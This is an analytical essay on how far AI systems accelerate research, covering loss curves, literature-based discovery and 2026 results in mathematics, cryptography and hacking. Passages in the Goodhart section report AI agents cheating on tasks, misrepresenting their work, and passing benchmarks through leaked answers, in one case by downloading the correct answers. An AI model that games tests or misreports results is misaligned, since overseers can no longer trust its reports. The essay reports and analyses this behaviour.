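In November 2026, OpenAI published a more direct measure of progress, the pretraining loss of its models. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same measure as the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing between,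 which in this example is 2. Lower values of both are better.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on internal code that the models had not seen in training. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and 14 percent a year in the second.

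The loss depends on how much computing power the company used, how good its data and algorithms were, and when it chose to start a large training run. A thousand new AI researchers, one brilliant idea or a new data centre could each produce the same curve, so the curve is not enough to conclude that AI made research seven times faster.

A sudden drop in loss could also come from human work in earlier years. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI solved its scaling problem, applied its accumulated ideas and then used computing power it already had, the loss would drop sharply without any speed-up from AI. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers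 it the default explanation.

Some evidence favours better methods over sheer computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of computing. This doesn't show whether people or AI systems found the better methods or, if AI systems did, whether they did so by searching more or by thinking better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects a burst of new training methods, partly due to AI, as early as 2027, so he seems to think most of AI's contribution is still to come.

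Pretraining loss also does not reflect much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability, while o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A company could therefore gain a considerable lead that its loss curve would not show.

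For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators access to confidential information about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

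If experts with inside access can't agree on how much faster a company has become, a rival government is unlikely to estimate it well, which makes temporal surprise more likely. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how they divide research spending between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. These figures would help separate the possible causes of a faster loss curve.

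### Doing research and choosing it

Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts did. They also mention an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

If a program could score solutions to the safety problem, the AI systems may have won by trying more methods than people had time for, rather than by thinking better than a good expert. That would support the view that quantity can produce better research, at least where progress is easy to measure.

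Deciding which research is worth doing is a different skill. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI systems are sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. But predicting the result of a planned experiment may be easier than judging whether the result would matter.

Today's AI systems can also be unreliable researchers. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues note. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

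Poor judgement does the most harm when tests need a lot of time and computing power. If each test takes a month and thousands of chips, a company has to choose a few ideas to test in advance, and adding researchers mostly gives it more ideas to choose from. AI researchers who are assumed to be as capable as a good human expert would choose as well as people do.

### The Goodhart objection

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this effect would prevent a company from reaching general superintelligence by automating AI research inside its own data centre. The AI systems would keep improving on the company's tests and would seem to be approaching superintelligence, but much of the improvement would not carry over to the outside world.

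Reed argues that AI models become good at the tasks they can practise, which is why they can pass a law exam and still be unable to work as lawyers. For most tasks, AI companies have plenty of descriptions but no record of how people did them. Code is an exception, because the text that programmers leave behind is the work itself. Reed compares training on descriptions to teaching a chess program with commentary instead of games. He thinks more efficient learning won't help if there is nothing relevant to learn from.

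Simulations would not supply the missing information either. An AI researcher that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation of the task is realistic. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows how customers will react to a new product until someone offers it to them. Reed concludes that AI companies will need slow, expensive deployment throughout the economy to make their systems good at most things.

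There is good evidence that agents exploit tests. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code fixes that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried their system on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read its code, they found that five of the 11 relied on leaked answers or other unfair advantages. On one task about financial questions, the system had downloaded the correct answers from the internet and looked them up.

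But the other six successes passed the audit, and the hidden scorer in the Kaggle experiment let agents keep improving for three days, so better tests can reduce the problem. They work best in AI research, where, as Chan and colleagues point out, agents can quickly try a change and see whether it speeds up their own progress. In fields such as biology, feedback may remain slow and expensive.

Reed is also objecting to a more ambitious claim than the one at issue here. A dangerous lead does not require an AI that can win elections or run any company. Being good at writing software and able to design one kind of weapon might be enough, and Reed accepts that practice is easiest to get in software. His example of a task that needs outside experience is choosing which drone design would help Ukraine most. A state with its own army and test ranges could get that experience without selling anything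 to the public.

Assuming that the AI systems are as good as human experts weakens the objection further. A million such systems would already have much of the practical knowledge that Reed thinks today's models lack. They would still need to test new ideas in the world, as experts do, but they would be better than today's agents at recognizing when a benchmark result was too good to be true.

If Reed is right about most fields, though, it is harder to prepare a surprise in secret. A company that needs data from hospitals, factories and armies has to deploy its systems there first, and the people who use them will notice what the systems can do.

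## What complete recall of the literature adds

An AI researcher that remembers everything it has read would have an advantage in fields that people have divided among many specialists. Benjamin Jones (2009), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, argues that as knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Innovators respond by studying longer and narrowing their expertise. Each person can then do less alone, so innovation depends more on teams, and economic growth may slow.

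Jones's data on inventors fit this account. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn. Age at first invention hardly differed between fields, perhaps because people in fields with more to learn narrowed their subject instead of studying longer. Cheaper communication could also explain the larger teams, but not why inventors started later.

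*Against the burden of knowledge*, an online essay, objects that a new discovery often replaces old knowledge completely, leaving the next generation less to learn. Astronomers, for example, no longer need to master Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles. This surely happens, but the rising age at first invention suggests it has not happened often enough to offset the growth of knowledge.

In his later work on AI, Jones suggests that the ability to combine knowledge from many fields may be an essential advantage of machines. His model of bottlenecks also shows that saving reading time alone would help little. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, if researchers spend a tenth of their budget on finding and reading earlier work and AI makes this instant and free, progress becomes 1.23 times as fast. If they spend three tenths, it becomes about twice as fast. Recall could matter more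 if it led to ideas that separate specialists would miss.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1986 that the scientific literature contains many such ideas, which he called "undiscovered public knowledge". One group of papers might show that A affects B, and another that B affects C. If nobody reads both groups, nobody concludes that A might affect C.

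His first example concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later search tool, describes his search. In the literature on Raynaud's, Swanson found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells. He then searched for papers on these blood factors whose titles did not mention Raynaud's. Some showed that dietary fish oil made blood thinner and red cells more flexible. He therefore proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

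He also had to check that the idea was new. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) describes looking for two literatures that do not cite each other and that no other paper cites together. Finding such a pair shows only that nobody has published the connection, since someone may have thought of it privately. The chain of reasoning identifies a hypothesis worth testing but does not prove that A affects C.

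Researchers at Albany Medical College soon tested this one. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon (1989)* reports a trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the fish oil group's median time before an attack in the cold had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, five of the 11 who took fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease did not benefit.

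In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for his argument. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) later pooled randomised trials of Raynaud's treatments, including three of essential fatty acids, which include the active ingredients of fish oil. It found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements, although most of the trials were old and of poor quality. Fish oil, the best-known discovery from combining literatures, may therefore not be an effective treatment for Raynaud's.

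Swanson's second example has held up better. He found eleven indirect links between migraine and a lack of magnesium, and by 1996 more than twelve research groups had reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took magnesium.

### Too many connections

Swanson and Smalheiser wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help find more examples. A user chooses two subjects, and the program lists the words that appear both in titles of papers on the first and in titles of papers on the second, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative words. An expert then decides whether any of these words point to a real argument. In ten years they published seven examples, all in biomedicine. One was the possible danger that a drug that seemed to protect against Alzheimer's disease might also make patients' thinking worse.

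Swanson and Smalheiser expected the number of possible connections to grow much faster than the literature. The medical database they used held eight million records in 1996, which form about 32 trillion pairs. A reader who spent one second on each pair would need a million years. A million AI researchers working at the same rate could finish in one year, so recall becomes much more useful when combined with large numbers of researchers.

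Most pairs, however, do not lead to a discovery. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* tested whether a program could pick out Swanson's discoveries by counting how many intermediate links two subjects share. The program ranked fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. A more sophisticated measure ranked both lower. A researcher who tested the Raynaud's candidates in order, with 32 patients per trial, would have needed more than 32,000 patients before reaching fish oil.

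Judging the later programs was also difficult. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, observes that developers usually tested their systems by checking whether they could rediscover Swanson's results, because the field had no other agreed standard. One group proposed four new uses for the drug thalidomide, but such proposals had to wait until researchers at a laboratory took an interest. Kostoff, in *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?*, gives examples of claimed discoveries that should have been checked more thoroughly before being reported.

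### Forgotten solutions

Mathematics avoids part of this difficulty, because a mathematician can check an old proof without a clinical trial. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems scattered across many publications. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to tell which had been solved and which had been forgotten, so in 2023 he began collecting them on a website.

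In October 2025 the site listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5 (2025)*, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and partial results on ten more.

An OpenAI researcher joked that GPT-5 had "solved" one of them by realising that someone else had done so 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that the company's vice president for science then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. He had mistaken a literature search for a discovery by the model, and he later deleted the post.

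It is still hard to tell whether a result produced by AI is new. *From Solvers to Research (2026)*, a survey of AI in mathematics, lists 57 Erdős problems on which AI made progress with little human help and for which nobody has identified comparable earlier work. It lists another 24 for which someone later found comparable earlier work, and the same may happen for some of the 57. In one project, which screened 700 open problems, AI found answers to 13. Eight of the answers were already in the literature and five seemed to be new.

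Even new solutions may owe much to wide reading. In *FrontierMath Erdős (2026)*, co-author Bloom writes that many of the problems AI solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes exceptions for a few, such as the unit distance conjecture. A well-read expert with enough free time could probably have solved most of the others, so they are good examples of what a purely quantitative advantage can achieve.

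### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, tries to answer questions that nobody has answered in print. Copies of the company's Gemini model propose hypotheses based on the literature, criticise them and compare them in simulated debates. A rating system like the one used in chess then ranks the hypotheses.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested the system on a question whose answer his team had found through years of work but had not yet published. The team wanted to know why almost identical pieces of DNA appear in many different species of bacteria. After two days, its top hypothesis matched the team's answer, which was that the DNA spreads by picking up tails from different viruses.

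However, New Scientist reported that the material given to the system included a 2023 paper in which the same team had described this DNA taking tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could use only tails from viruses in the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already in print, but in different places. The system made a connection that its users knew to be correct and valuable, but it had been given the right papers, so it avoided much of the selection problem that left fish oil ranked 1,025th.

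### Patel's question

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei in 2023 why language models, which had memorised so much of human knowledge, had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when two things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure. His imagined example has the same form as Swanson's fish oil hypothesis.

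Part of the answer is probably that knowing two facts is not enough to connect them. Someone has to consider that pair among trillions and recognise that it is worth pursuing. The chatbots of 2023 mostly answered one question at a time and stopped after a few paragraphs.

AI models have since made connections of the kind Patel had in mind, most clearly in mathematics. GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196 in about 80 minutes. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says the work reveals a previously undescribed connection between two fields. These are the study of how whole numbers break up into prime factors and the study of random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. Tao thought the connection could be a meaningful contribution well beyond the problem itself.

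Such successes came from many attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database that put AI's success rate on Erdős problems at only one to two percent. That rate is good enough for proofs, which are easy to check, but it would be far too low if each attempt required a clinical trial.

The models of 2023 already had enormous recall but made few connections between the things they recalled. Later models read more, partly because they can search the internet, but the larger change is that they reason better and work on a problem for much longer. This suggests that recall is valuable only when there is also enough effort to examine many combinations and enough judgement to choose among them.

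### When distant ideas pay

*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models when it makes sense to combine ideas from very different fields. In the model, each company chooses how far apart the ideas it tries to combine are. Distant combinations succeed less often, but they add more to knowledge and earn more when they succeed. AI makes all combinations easier, especially distant ones.

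In the paper's baseline, a successful combination at distance 3 is worth about 1.5 times as much as one at distance 1, but attempts at it succeed less often. Without AI, an attempt at distance 1 is worth about five times as much on average as one at distance 3. If AI does half of the research tasks, successes become 4.5 times as frequent at distance 3 and 1.6 times as frequent at distance 1, so an attempt at distance 1 is then worth less than twice as much.

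Competition has the opposite effect. An innovation earns profits only until another replaces it, and AI helps rivals innovate faster too. At the model's discount rate of 5 percent, a success is worth 6.7 years of profit if a replacement arrives every ten years on average, but only 1.8 if one arrives every two years. Distant combinations lose the most value because they give others more opportunities to build on. In the baseline simulation, companies therefore attempt more and more distant combinations until AI does about 80 percent of research tasks, and then retreat to safer ones. With other plausible numbers, the retreat begins at 25 percent.

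These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The retreat also depends on rivals being able to build on each success. A government that kept its discoveries secret and did not need a profit would have less reason to avoid distant combinations, so the most surprising combinations might come from secret programs rather than competitive markets.

Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent. But after the AI system AlphaFold2 predicted the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown. AI seems to draw researchers towards subjects with plenty of data, but it can also supply data where there was none.

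### Delay, surprise and rivals

So far, better recall has mostly removed delays. Some of the Erdős solutions had been in print for decades, and Penadés's team had found its answer before the AI did. Removing a delay can still cause a temporal surprise, for example if an AI system finds the solution to the last unsolved problem in building a device in a forgotten journal.

Several such surprises could come close together, because unnoticed connections have accumulated in the literature for more than a century. The first actor to search it thoroughly would find the most valuable ones at once. After that, new connections would appear only as fast as researchers published new results, so most of the gain from recall would come in a single burst.

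A lead based on this burst would probably be short, because rival companies train their models on much the same public literature and anyone with access to a good model can run the same search. Genewein and colleagues expect the mental work that today's AI can do to become a commodity, with one supplier easily replaced by another. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a search that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Governments could also use AI to detect a rival's progress by watching every field for a sudden stop in publication, like the one that hinted at the Manhattan Project.

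Private records are the main exception. Companies hold unpublished results, including many failed experiments, and governments hold decades of classified weapons research. Few people are cleared to read more than a small part of a classified archive, so it may contain even more unnoticed connections than the open literature. A government that let its AI systems read all of it could find things that no rival could find from public sources.

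## AI results in mathematics, cryptography and hacking

Mathematicians and programmers can test most ideas without waiting for physical experiments, so speed and parallelism should help them more than they help chemists. In 2026 AI systems settled several famous problems in mathematics, found weaknesses in an old form of encryption and helped hackers break into more computers. Some of these results came mostly from a lot of well-organised work, while others needed an idea that nobody had published.

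### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. Like most proofs for human readers, it leaves out steps that experts find obvious. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a programming language such as Lean, so that a computer can check it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London holds a five-year grant to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

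In August 2026 a team of dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean, proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced about six billion tokens. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens per working day, that would take one person 12,000 working days, or almost fifty years.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the staff wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents. But the agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from two earlier human projects. Buzzard said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only about what formalisation can now do. The central ideas were decades old. Formalising them took an enormous amount of expert labour, which speed and parallelism can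 supply.

Having many agents wasn't enough, though. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which others, so that any agent can see which ones are ready to prove. Agents also checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones.

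Even the plan the agents shared underestimated their speed. On the morning of the fifth day, it allowed one to three weeks to finish a major part of the proof. The agents finished that part at about 9:40 that evening.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Lance Martin, 2026) describes a repeat of the proof with 1,000 agents, one of which led the others. It took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, with no researcher steering the work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of team size, because the agents also used a newer model and started with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. Still, a thousand agents managed to work on one project, unlike the overcrowded team of 100 that Wang and colleagues tested, probably because this proof breaks into thousands of separate statements and Lean can check each one automatically.

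### The longest proof

A finite group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same. Mathematicians have proved that all finite groups are built from a known list of "simple" ones. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 authors.

In early 2026 a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the University of Warwick began using AI to formalise parts of a very large mathematical proof. In *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, 韩 (2026) reports that the team proved four key theorems in about seven months. The first of the four had previously taken fifteen people six years.

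The project also provides a rare measurement of serial depth. Its network contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depended on the previous one was 458 statements long. If every statement took equally long, even unlimited workers could be at most about 66 times as fast as one worker (30,298/458). In practice, working in parallel made the project 4.2 times as fast. One reason the gain was not larger may be that the team required changes that could affect the whole project to be made one at a time.

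In September, a member of the team said that a complete formalisation was still a huge distance away. Less than two months later, the company Axiom Math released one. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, repeat | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
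| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| Human contribution | Occasional comments on priorities | Milestones and proved lemmas at the start | Direction by engineers and mathematicians |

People probably contributed more to Axiom's project than to the Fermat proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. Besides transcribing known proofs, the project exposed 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correction, and the team had to take a different route to prove one theorem. The project also produced a new result in group theory. Checking everything carefully, which people rarely have time to do, can therefore also lead to new mathematics.

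### The Jacobian conjecture

Other results of 2026 started without a proof to follow. One concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture applies, for example, to a rule that turns three numbers into three new ones using only addition and multiplication. The rule's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, different inputs that are close together give different outputs. According to the conjecture, the rule can then be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output, however far apart they are.

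The AI model Fable found a rule for which this is false:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can confirm this by hand in minutes.

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thinks brute force was highly unlikely to find the rule. He notes that the determinant of such a rule could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one, and all of them have to cancel. The rule's three polynomials have only 120 coefficients each, so there are 360 to adjust. Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 rules, far too many for any realistic number of AI researchers to try.

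But Tao's remark rules out only finding the example by blind search. Mathematicians have since explained the example geometrically, and a large group of good experts might have found it by exploring that geometry systematically.

The 87 years that the conjecture remained open are also weaker evidence of superhuman thinking than they seem. If, on average, a hundred mathematicians spent a tenth of their time on it, they did 870 years of work in total. A thousand copies of a good expert, working at human speed, would do that much work in less than eleven months, though they might have repeated one another's failures.

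### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes below x differs from a simple estimate by little more than the square root of x. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

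*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, in which he credits both himself and Claude. Alpöge wanted to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for primes. From then on, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a chain of mathematical operations should be, was enough to make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

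Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the proof took months of joint work with an exceptionally talented mathematician and that current AI could not have found it alone. He also complains that a proof equivalent to 250,000 pages is hardly elegant. This second criticism soon became much weaker. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed a version from 25 November that has only 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

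The proof is the best candidate here for a qualitative advantage, because generations of leading mathematicians had tried and failed to find it. But Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November. If that result was essential, other experts had less than six weeks to use it, so their failure to find the proof is weak evidence of a qualitative advantage. Speed may have mattered as much as insight. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was working on a different possible proof, but he says his 940-page manuscript has problems and is far from ready.

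The case is an unusually well-documented temporal surprise. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters seldom update their numbers, so informed observers probably expected a proof somewhat earlier, though nowhere near as early as 2026. Claude did no better, putting the chance of such a proof within a 40-day period at 0.05 percent.

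AI systems solved other famous problems in short runs. In September OpenAI released a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its agents apparently needed 88 hours, but Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, points to earlier human research and asks what counts as an AI discovery. In November a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run (The Quantum Insider, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, 2026).

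### An assumption that fell

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a different kind of surprise, because an entire field had used it as a working assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives values for up to three variables and is met if at least one of them has the value given. The task is to determine whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all settings takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but the number of steps they needed still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable. They hypothesized that, for some fixed number δ above zero, no method solves every puzzle in fewer than 2^(δn) steps.

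For 27 years, computer scientists relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. They could rarely prove directly that a problem was hard, so they showed instead that a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. In October 2026, AI systems found a method that solves 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps, which means the exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a stronger version of the hypothesis is also false, and that many results about hard problems are no longer supported. Those problems may still be hard.

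The practical effect may also be small. A method that takes 2^(n/log n) steps, with the logarithm to base 2, would refute the hypothesis but still need about 2^102 steps for a puzzle with 1,024 variables, more than any computer could finish. The question of whether P equals NP, or roughly whether puzzles like 3-SAT have a truly fast method, remains open.

OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October with a proof in Lean. Anthropic then posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and disclosed that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October without human input. The two companies reached the same unexpected result separately and almost simultaneously, which suggests that neither had much of a lead.

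For at least ten days, however, Anthropic had the core of a method that contradicted a basic assumption of the field, and almost nobody outside the company could have known. Both companies chose to publish, but a state with a similar system might have kept its findings secret, and outsiders would have continued to rely on the false assumption.

Human researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release, so they were able to understand the idea. But simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, especially when everyone expects the opposite to be true. Fast, numerous researchers may have an advantage here that has little to do with cleverness. A human expert who tries to refute a hypothesis that most colleagues believe risks years of a career, while a company can assign a few hundred agents to it for a week and lose only the cost of running them.

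### Encryption

Much of modern encryption also rests on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. The RSA system, for example, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can recover the primes can read messages or forge signatures. In 1,024-bit RSA, the public number has about 309 digits. The US standards agency stopped approving keys of this length for new signatures after 2013, but some old systems still use them.

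Google DeepMind's agents found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA within weeks. Human experts guided them, so the result doesn't show what the agents could have done alone. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one weakness involves getting around older protections on digital signatures, and the other involves breaking 1,024-bit keys in bulk. Few specialists were surprised that such keys were weak, and most important systems had long since moved to larger ones.

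The slow retirement of these keys is more worrying than their weaknesses. The new research took weeks, but organisations had still not replaced all the keys thirteen years after the official warning. If AI researchers found a similar weakness in a widely used system today, organisations would still replace it at the usual slow pace.

Governments have begun to act on this possibility. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, as Digg recounts in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). It also reported that the agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team in coordination with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses that their models had found.

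The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and it does not announce a pause. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The restriction seems sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses are, or whether the models found them through long searches or new ideas.

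The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would delay the people who repair encryption but might not delay those who want to break it.

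### A better hacker

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at hacking. They were to use it to secure their software before attackers had anything similar. The research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear.

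Seven months is a modest temporal surprise, and it came from a better model rather than more copies of an old one. But a model can be ahead of the AI trend without being ahead of people. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the new models as doing work that previously required skilled human operators, with much greater scale, scope and speed. This comes close to the definition of a quantitative advantage. The report also mentions accounts that Mythos was able to breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours.

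Defenders had a short head start. On 9 June Anthropic launched for general use a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

### More of the same attacks

The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 mostly did not depend on exceptional models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

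Japan's figures give an idea of the possible scale. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the October breaches probably involved AI, but nobody knows how many would have happened without it.

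This is the clearest case so far of harm from quantity alone. Suppose 2 percent of organisations have failed to repair a well-known flaw. A group of human hackers with time to try 100 organisations breaks into two. With agents that try 100,000, the same group breaks into 2,000 without any new ideas. More attempts do not help against an organisation that has repaired the flaw, which is why ordinary precautions still work well.

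The attackers can do harm without a technological lead because they only have to be faster than their targets. They use models that anyone can download or buy, and they may be far behind the best AI companies.

Defenders can multiply their efforts too. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the widely used Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. But repairs work only once they are installed, and a water company or small business may have no one to install them quickly. CSIS warns of severe vulnerability until AI defences are in wide use, and notes that the best results from these defences so far come mostly from controlled tests and pilot projects.

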